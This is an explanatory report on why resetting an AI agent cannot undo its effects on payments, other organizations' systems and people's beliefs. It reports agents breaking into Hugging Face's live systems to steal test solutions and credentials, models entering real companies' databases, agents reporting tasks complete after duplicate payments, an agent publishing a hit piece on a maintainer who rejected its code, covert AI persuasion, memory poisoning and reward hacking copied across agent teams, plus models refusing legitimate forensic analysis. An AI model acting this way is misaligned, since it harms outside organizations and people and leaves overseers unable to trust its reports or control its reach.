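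Recipients can also share an email with people it was never sent to. Pike posted the note publicly on Bluesky, and programmers discussed it on Hacker News and Lobsters. The next day, Willison reproduced it in full and saved everything that the Village's web page had loaded, including logs. A later news article by Hawking, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quoted from the note and from Pike's reply. Sage had been publishing the agents' work all along, and the email ended with a notice that conversations with the AI were public by default. Deleting Pike's post and Sage's logs would not remove the note from Willison's site or undo the opinions that the note's many readers had formed of the project.

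Copies can also preserve errors after the original is corrected. Willison's article quotes the December 2025 version of Tekofsky's report, which said the agents sent about 300 emails. Sage has since amended the report, which now describes 300 attempts and adds that only a few dozen reached anyone. The quotation on Willison's site still has the old wording, which mentions that most of the addresses were invented but not how few emails arrived.

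## Payments made by an agent that is then reset

Unlike most emails, a payment can sometimes be taken back after it is sent, because banks and card networks have procedures for correcting mistakes. Whether an operator can use them depends on how the agent paid.

### When a payment becomes final

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and that bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank. This is called a chargeback. The card networks decide which grounds count, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, or a charge processed twice, and set the time limits, which are often around 120 days. The merchant can contest the claim, for example by showing that it received two separate orders.

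Instant payments become final within seconds. In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs an instant payment system called FedNow under a federal rule, *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022). The Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank, and that credit is "final and irrevocable when made". The recipient's bank must then make the money available to its customer immediately. Lead Bank, which offers payments over FedNow and a private network called RTP, says that neither network supports reversals. A sender can only request a return, which may not recover the money.

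The recipient's bank can ask for more time before accepting a payment if it has reason to think the recipient is not entitled to the money. The rule's examples are sanctions and fraud, and a second payment to a regular supplier would probably not raise suspicion of either.

Someone can still bring a legal claim over a final payment. The FedNow rule preserves the Federal Reserve's right to recover money under the law of mistake. Consumers can also get a refund from their own bank for a transfer they did not authorize. If the bank has no right to recover the money through FedNow, the payment stands and the bank bears the loss. Customers generally have one year after being notified of a debit to tell the bank they object to it.

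Bank wires work similarly. The Federal Reserve's wire system, Fedwire, falls under another part of the same regulation (Federal Reserve Board, 2022). Someone who wires money by mistake can usually demand it back, and can sue if the recipient refuses. New York law makes an exception for some recipients who were owed the money, which mattered in Citibank's case.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and there is normally no bank that can reverse a payment made on it. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

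### One invoice, three payments

Suppose an operator has $5,000 in the bank and asks an agent to pay a $500 invoice. The operator's software saves a snapshot, and then the agent pays. An unrelated program crashes, and the software restores the snapshot. The agent now sees the invoice as unpaid and pays it again. The crash, restore and payment then happen once more.

| | Payments in the agent's record | Bank balance | Total received by the supplier |
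|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| First payment | 1 | $4,500 | $500 |
| First restore | 0 | $4,500 | $500 |
| Second payment | 1 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Second restore | 0 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Third payment | 1 | $3,500 | $1,500 |

The agent's records now show only one payment. To discover the mistake, the agent would have to read the bank's list of transactions or notice that the account once held $5,000. Checking the balance just before and after the third payment would not reveal it, because the balance falls by the expected $500, from $4,000 to $3,500. The supplier can see the mistake more easily, since its books show three payments for one invoice. It might refund $1,000, credit the money towards the next invoice, or wait to see whether anyone asks.

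Zheng and colleagues reproduced this failure with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference numbers. They saved the agent's state just before it paid. All 10 runs in which they restored that state produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restore. This was a small test of a single model, but the result is unlikely to depend much on the model, because any agent restored to that point would see the invoice as unpaid.

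Restoring the agent may not even fix what went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model analyze 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Why the bank does not recognize the second request

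Programmers dealt with a version of this problem long before AI agents. If a program sends a payment request and receives no reply, it cannot determine whether the request or the reply got lost. Retrying might charge the customer twice, and giving up might leave the bill unpaid.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes the payment company Stripe's rules for these keys. If a new request has the same key and details as an earlier one, Stripe returns the result of the original charge instead of charging again. If the key is the same but the details differ, Stripe rejects the request.

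An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment if the sender keeps the key and reuses it when retrying. An ordinary program can store the key with the request and resend both. A restored agent has lost any key it generated after the snapshot, so it writes a new request with a new key, and the bank treats it as a new payment.

Computing the key from the text of the request does not reliably help. Zheng and colleagues note that even a model set to always choose the likeliest next word can produce different text on different runs, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. If the payment note reads "Invoice 1042" on one run and "Payment for inv. 1042" on the next, the keys will differ. It would be safer for ordinary code to build the key from the supplier's name and invoice number, which a restore does not change. Another option is to generate the key before saving the snapshot,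 so that the restored agent still has it. Both remedies require a payment service that accepts keys.

Li measured how much keys help in 25,930 simulated episodes, using nine models and six made-up services. The simulation lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice, and accurately recorded every action. In a comparison using four of the models, letting every service accept keys cut the share of episodes with a duplicate from 28 to 4 percent. Li did not restore any agents, so they could still remember their first attempt.

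When a reply got lost, the stronger models saw an error and checked whether the first attempt had worked, so they repeated the action in only 0.5 percent of episodes. A restored agent doesn't remember the first attempt and sees no error, only an invoice that looks unpaid, so it has less reason to check.

An agent can also check too early. When the first request was still being processed, the stronger models found no trace of it and ended up with a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes. Restoring the environment a few seconds after a payment could cause the same problem.

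In Li's results for these slow requests, agents that retried with their original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts. When the first attempt had carried no key, 68 percent of 56 retries caused a duplicate. Agents made up a new key for the retry in only two cases, and both caused duplicates. That is a very small sample, but a restore can put an agent in that position every time.

The agent may not tell the operator about a duplicate payment. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate. In the invoice example, the agent would report one payment of $500, the only one in its own record.

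### A log that survives the restore

Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 problems from 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph has the most, with eight or more, while OpenHands and Vercel AI have one each. However, popular frameworks attract more reports.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action, including the tool, the details of the request and the branch of the agent's history it belongs to. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient.

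If the agent tries to pay the same invoice again, ACRFence would return the original receipt without contacting the bank. If the new request has a different purpose, such as paying someone else, ACRFence would block it and show the earlier entry. The agent could then proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch.

ACRFence is also meant to catch permissions that come back after a restore. Suppose a manager gives an agent permission to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. Restoring the agent to an earlier snapshot brings back the permission and erases the agent's memory of using it. In the tests, a service that checked only whether the permission was genuine accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used permissions rejected every reuse.

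Zheng and colleagues tested these failures but did not build ACRFence, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work. They acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a request or be deceived. Some ordinary payments would also be hard to judge. If a supplier sends two separate $500 invoices, the second payment may look like a repeat of the first, and blocking it would leave a real bill unpaid.

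The log would also have to be stored where the reset cannot erase it. To prevent duplicate payments, an operator therefore has to deliberately let some information about the earlier attempt, such as the old receipt, through the reset.

### An agent that forgot what was in its wallet

In February 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away a large amount of cryptocurrency after a session reset. Its owner, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. A stranger then created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked it for money.

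Then the session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, which cleared the conversation but kept the agent's files. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of giving money away, but not that it already owned 52 million tokens, which it had never written to a file.

Someone asked the agent for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all. Pash valued them at roughly $450,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000.

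This was a single oversized payment rather than a duplicate, but the cause was similar. The tokens were stored outside the agent, so they stayed in the wallet when the conversation was lost, but the agent's record of them did not. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed this mistake, unlike the one in the invoice example.

Pash does not mention recovering any of the tokens. But the story of the mistake attracted attention, people traded the token, and each trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet. By the end of the day, nobody had repaired the mistake, and the same session that made it had over $300,000 in its wallet.

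Agents can also lose money when someone deceives them. In May 2026, the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* reported that an attacker had tricked two AI agents into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

### Citibank asks for its money back

Citibank made the best-documented attempt to recover a very large mistaken payment, in a case that did not involve AI. The bank handled a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting payments from the company and passing them on to its lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

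According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *In Re* (2022), Citibank's software sent money out of the bank unless staff changed three settings, and they changed only one. Three people approved the payment, all believing the $894 million would stay in an internal account.

An employee discovered the error the next morning in a routine check of the previous day's records, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which gave them a strong reason to keep the money.

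Citibank sued within days, and the court quickly froze the disputed money. But in February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (published on Justia) that the lenders could keep it. Under New York law, a recipient can keep a mistaken payment if it settles a genuine debt and the recipient neither obtained it by misrepresentation nor had notice of the mistake. The payments exactly matched what Revlon owed, and Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect a bank like Citibank of such an error.

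The appeal court overturned this decision in September 2022. It held that the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked questions, and that they were not yet entitled to the money because the loan was not due. In December, Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Citibank had settled with all ten holdouts and that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned. The court dismissed the case after the last of the holdouts agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

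Recovery took more than two years, and the mistake also affected other banks. After the 2021 ruling, loan agreements began to include clauses requiring lenders to return payments made in error, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022).

The supplier that received $1,500 has a weaker claim to the extra $1,000 than Revlon's lenders had to the money they received, unless the operator owes the supplier for something else. Three payments for one invoice are also an obvious sign of a mistake. But hiring a lawyer could easily cost more than $1,000, so the operator mostly depends on the supplier's goodwill.

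The operator probably cannot pass the loss to its bank either. US law protects consumers against transfers they did not authorize, but people who were tricked into authorizing a payment cannot get a refund, according to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*. Someone who gave an agent access to an account would struggle to argue that its payments were unauthorized, and a bank that carried out three valid instructions has arguably made no error. The FedNow rule does not settle the question, since it discusses the word "agent" only to explain that it means a bank in the standard format for payment messages.

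## Changes inside other organizations' systems

A supplier that is paid three times for one invoice can see the payments in its own accounts, but an organization may see no sign that an agent has entered its computers. The agent's operator may also not know that there is anyone to notify.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test's solutions and went looking for them. According to OpenAI (2026), they took solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that did most of the work and that OpenAI never intended to release.

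### What the agents took and what they changed

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give people and programs access). The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers.

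Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to that summary, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The agents had also read some records of customers' searches.

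In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI describes how the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging. They posted some of this material publicly. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive of CyberGym material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

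The agents altered much less. One agent modified a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft, but nobody merged it into the product. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it. Hugging Face also checked its published software against the expected digests, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and they matched.

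Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It only needed a copy of the solutions to pass the test. But OpenAI acknowledges that the agents had shown they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. If their task had rewarded deleting or changing records, Hugging Face might have had far more to restore.

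### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done before it could repair everything. It identified about 17,600 of their actions, from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. According to noze, 7,677 of these were on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

Hugging Face's own records showed only part of this activity. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base, and matched these logs with the platform's records.

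Hugging Face used AI models to analyze the actions because reading through so many by hand would have taken too long. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and this also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. Within hours, the models reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials involved, which Hugging Face would have expected to take days.

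Much of what the agents had sent was encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up once Hugging Face decoded the messages. A company that stopped after the simple search could have left the other three quarters of the stolen secrets still working.

Even the decoded record covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. OpenAI had its own records of what its agents did. On 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' complete execution traces and $100 million worth of computing, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

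The network logs showed no bulk extraction of data, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't mean no data left. At least one large file did, since OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded 731 megabytes of private CyberGym material from a user's account. noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized code changes or branches, but also mentions the draft change, whose branch OpenAI says no longer exists. The review may have counted only changes and branches that still existed.

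### What the owner can restore

Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised. noze reports that an agent had left self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so ending those programs would not have been enough. Rebuilding a machine is much like resetting an agent's sandbox, but only Hugging Face could rebuild these machines.

The owner of altered data can often restore it from a backup, but this also erases any work done since the backup was made. Suppose a company backs up its customer database at midnight. At ten in the morning an agent wrongly changes 30 records, and by the time somebody notices at five, the staff have made 200 legitimate changes. Restoring the backup would correct the 30 records but erase the 200 changes. It would be better to restore only the 30 records, but the company has to know which they are. An operator who has logged the agent's actions can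 supply the list.

Restoring a backup cannot undo the copying of data, because the original never changed. The owner can only look for the copies and ask whoever holds them to delete them. When OpenAI found that its agents had stored material in an account on another company's service, it arranged to preserve the files as evidence and then remove them from public view. That dealt with the copies OpenAI knew about, but nobody can prove that a file that was public for several days has no other copies. Encryption does make a stray copy of the CyberGym archive less useful to a stranger. The maintainers of these tests cannot make the old solutions secret again, though they can write new problems.

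The organization that issued a stolen credential can make it harmless, even if the thief keeps it, by revoking it so that its systems no longer accept it. It can then issue a new one to the rightful user. Hugging Face did this for the credentials it knew the agents had taken, and then began replacing others as a precaution. The agents' logs may still contain the old credentials, but those credentials should no longer give access to anything.

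Replacing credentials works only if the owner replaces the right ones. noze reports that the stolen secrets included a signing key, which a service uses to mark the credentials it issues as genuine. Anyone with the key can forge credentials, so the owner has to replace the key and every credential already issued with it. Revoking a credential also does not recover anything taken while it still worked.

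Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This takes one person a few minutes, but many programs may use the same token, and each stops working until its owner updates it. Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. Schneier asked why the US government was not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent because the case looked more like recklessness.

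### Two companies investigating the same agents

OpenAI could stop its tests and rebuild its own machines, but neither step would repair anything at Hugging Face. For most of the incident, OpenAI did not know that Hugging Face needed repairs.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents enter its systems. It cuts them off on the 13th. | The tests continue. |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion, with the operator unknown. | |
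| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe. |
| 19 | | An alert reveals unusual activity by agents on its own network. |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and realizes that the two cases are probably one. |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible. |
| 27 | Publishes its timeline. | |
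| 28 | | Reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion about a week before OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had been using as a shared message store, and began rebuilding the affected cluster of machines. These steps repaired OpenAI's own environment. Even if OpenAI had stopped the tests on the 13th and restored every machine to a saved image, Hugging Face would still have had to replace the same credentials and rebuild the same nodes.

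A thorough reset might have made the repair harder. OpenAI recognized the connection because it had kept its agents' files and found Hugging Face's credentials in them. An operator that automatically wipes everything at the end of a run also deletes the record of what another organization needs to fix, unless it keeps a log elsewhere.

The list of affected systems kept growing after the tests had stopped. Of the four accounts that OpenAI reported on 28 July, the agents had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners. It had also found a few accounts that agents had used in other tests. The August report adds that agents in an unrelated experiment had created a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face as early as 26 May.

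### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations without Anthropic or the organizations it managed to reach knowing about any of the three intrusions. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 of its test runs, the same review in which it found the published package. One of the three organizations was the security company whose scanner had installed that package.

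Anthropic considers one of the other two the most serious. In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's actual operations. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped for that reason.

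In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model broke into another company's web application. This model did stop when it concluded that the target was real, which prevented further intrusion. But it had already gained access to the application, and the company still needed to be told.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not start notifying the organizations until 27 July. By 30 July, it had reached only two of them.

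An organization that doesn't know its credentials were stolen has no reason to replace them, so a credential stolen in April could have kept working until late July. Anthropic does not report that its models altered any of the database rows. If they had, the delay could have made the repair harder, because by July a company that keeps its backups for a month would have had only copies containing the error.

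Restoring Opus 4.7's environment before each of its four runs would still have left the company with four intrusions to investigate. The transcripts of the runs made it possible to discover these incidents, but they may also contain some of the credentials and data that the model saw. Anthropic says it cannot release more of the transcripts because it has to protect the affected organizations. Deleting the transcripts would remove one set of copies of the data, but it would also destroy the best record of what happened, which the organizations may want before they agree to the deletion.

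### Ordinary changes that other people build on

Many agents change other organizations' records with full permission, such as by booking rooms, opening support tickets or updating customer details. The organization often provides a way to cancel, but its staff and software may act on the new record before anyone cancels it.

The draft code change at Hugging Face is a documented example of this, although it was unauthorized. Opening the draft automatically started the repository's checks, which ran code the agent had supplied and sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the draft, and its branch no longer exists, but deleting the branch could not undo checks that had already run. Outside systems also acted automatically on the package that Anthropic's model published.

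An authorized booking can set off a similar chain of effects more slowly. Suppose the bookshop's owner discovers only after three days that her agent reserved the hall for the 12th instead of the 19th. The hall's software will probably have sent a confirmation and an invoice within minutes of the booking. That same afternoon, the hall's manager turned away a choir that wanted the 12th. The next day, the manager scheduled two people to work on the evening of the 12th, and one of them arranged childcare.

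The owner can cancel the booking in a minute, and the calendar will show the 12th as free again, but the choir has already paid for another hall. The manager can release her two workers, but she may owe them for the shift, and the childcare arrangement is not in any system she can edit. If another customer took the 19th during those three days, the bookshop has lost the date it needed. The hall might keep the deposit to cover its losses, or return it to keep a good customer.

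A support ticket mostly uses up people's time. If an agent reports a fault that doesn't exist, the software company may assign an engineer, who spends a morning trying to reproduce it. Closing the ticket stops the work but doesn't recover the time already spent. An error in a customer record can spread to other systems. If an agent enters the wrong delivery address, the supplier's warehouse may print it on a label, and the courier then has it in its own system. Correcting the supplier's record fixes the address for later parcels, but somebody has to contact the courier about this one.

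Mistakes like these can be harder to notice than an intrusion. Hugging Face's security software looks for unusual activity, and the agents' behavior was unusual. The hall's calendar shows an ordinary evening booking by a paying customer, which the manager has no reason to doubt. Only the bookshop knows when the author is coming, and if its owner has restored the agent to its nine o'clock state, the booking is no longer in the agent's notes.

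## Beliefs formed in people and in other AI agents

The hall's manager can clear the 12th in her calendar in seconds, but she will still remember that she turned away a choir for a mistaken booking. She may think less of the bookshop for it, and nobody can restore her earlier opinion from a backup. The owner can only explain what happened, which adds to what she remembers without erasing it. Psychologists have studied for decades how well such explanations work.

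### What a correction leaves behind

In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert asked people to read about a warehouse fire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the method, which researchers still use. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer open-ended questions. Some test their memory of the facts, and others ask for an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

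People typically keep referring to the flammable liquids in their answers. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, and in people who were warned beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

To measure how well a correction works, researchers compare people who read a claim and its correction with people who read only the claim and people who never saw it. The last group is the closest thing in psychology to the bookshop's nine o'clock snapshot. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually makes people rely less on the claim, but that they often still rely on it more than people who never saw it.

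False accusations may leave a larger effect after correction than false praise does. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a study in which corrections undid the effect of positive misinformation but not of negative misinformation. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative claims had moved people's attitudes further to begin with. For example, if a false compliment raises someone's reputation by 3 points, a false accusation lowers it by 5, and a correction reverses 3 points either way, the correction cancels the compliment but leaves 2 points of damage from the accusation.

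Participants in these experiments are sure to see the correction, usually soon after the claim, whereas a guest who reads the bookshop's invitation on Monday may not open the correction until the 13th. But participants have little reason to think hard about a fictional warehouse, while the guest has a practical reason to think about the correction, because they need to cancel a babysitter.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

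Agents can also change people's minds with arguments that nobody corrects afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and each person in one of these groups then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

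Eight weeks of using a chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, after a single openly persuasive conversation. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which would have given the covert version few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

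Measuring how long such changes last requires contacting people again later, but *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions only right after the exchange. An exception is Hackenburg's *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with an AI. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the AI could not increase their confidence even when researchers instructed it to.

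More than half of the change in opinion may therefore disappear within a month without any action by the operator. But people can act on their changed opinions in the meantime, and an action such as a donation is not undone when the opinion fades. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, mainly because they quickly produced more information. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

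People may also not learn for months that an AI was trying to persuade them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities and tailored to what the AI had inferred about a user's age, gender or politics. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the public 40 days later. Reddit banned the accounts, which stopped further comments but did not reverse any opinions the comments had changed. A user who had left the forum by April might never have heard that an AI wrote the argument.

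It is not clear how much AI persuasion happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than the studies suggest. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that agents are changing election results, but they apply less to an agent that needs to influence only one person, such as a supplier deciding whether to return a duplicate payment, because a lasting change in that person's mind would not show up in any poll.

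### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every submission. The agent then looked up his work and personal information and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four articles about the incident, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had presented invented details as fact.

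About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post instead of his article or the full GitHub discussion. His estimate is rough, since he was the target of the attack and it covers only people who chose to comment. But the pattern suggests that many of those readers had seen only one side of the story. They would not have known, for example, that Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners to learn from. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

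Several people tried to correct the record, with mixed results:

- Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account. In his third article, he judged that this had worked "for now".
- The agent published an apology within days but left the attack online.
- The operator, who came forward anonymously, said that the only response to the agent's reports of negative feedback had been to tell it to act more professionally.
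- The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It then withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, and admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

The last correction caused a new misunderstanding. Ars Technica had said the article did not meet its standards, and some readers took this to mean the attack itself might not have happened. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and explain exactly what was wrong with it. A web archive still has a copy of the article, in which one of the invented quotations warns that false content can become part of a "persistent public record".

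The operator could have removed the agent's post in a minute, but kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Restoring the agent's virtual machine would not have removed the post, because the agent's website was on GitHub's servers. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent, but asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record. If the account disappeared, people who remembered the accusations would find it harder to check them.

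Nobody has established how much of this the agent did by itself. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that it wrote the attack without the operator's direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The damage to his reputation is the same in each case. If the attack had intimidated the maintainers into accepting the code, they would have been more likely to accept the next change from a later run of the agent, even after a complete reset.

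Shambaugh also worried that an employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and that the chatbot might find the post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. When he asked several chatbots to research the incident, their safety filters often ended the conversation.

### What another agent keeps

If the employer's chatbot reads the post, the accusation enters its context, which is the text a model can use during a conversation. The context disappears when the conversation ends, but many agents also have a stored memory, such as notes or a database, from which their software copies material into later conversations. MJ Rathbun's configuration file describes this arrangement: the agent starts each session fresh, and "These files *are* your memory."

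An accusation can also affect a model's weights if the developer trains the model on the post or on a conversation about it. Training slightly adjusts a huge number of weights that the model also uses for other tasks, rather than storing the post as a separate entry that someone could later find and delete.

| Where the accusation is held | What removes it | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's context | Ending the conversation | Whoever runs that agent |
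| An agent's stored memory | Deleting the entry and anything derived from it | Whoever runs that agent |
| A model's weights | Returning to older weights, or training again without the text | The model's developer |
| A person's memory | No reliable method | Nobody |

When the other agent belongs to someone else, all four are outside state for the operator whose agent wrote the post. Suppose the bookshop's agent arranges the reading with the hall's booking agent, which saves a note that the bookshop holds its events on the 12th. If the bookshop's owner writes to correct the date, the hall's agent may move the booking but keep the note, and then suggest the 12th again when the bookshop next asks for a hall.

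Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary in an agent's memory can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher, and how nothing marks a stale entry as expired. They also warn of false entries that someone plants during an ordinary conversation and that affect the agent only much later. Checking the request at that point would not reveal the problem, because the harmful text is already in memory.

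Agents can persuade each other, but not in every case. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured persuasion between models, including some from different companies. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 clearly influenced Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 clearly influenced GPT-5.4 Mini. In another, several pairs showed no clear effect, including Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6, which had shown one of the strongest effects in the first experiment.

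### A cheat that other agents copied

Agents can influence each other without trying to persuade anyone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading commercial models. The design and predictions of each experiment were recorded before it started. Each programming problem the agents had to solve included one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and report a task that could not be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test.

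Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

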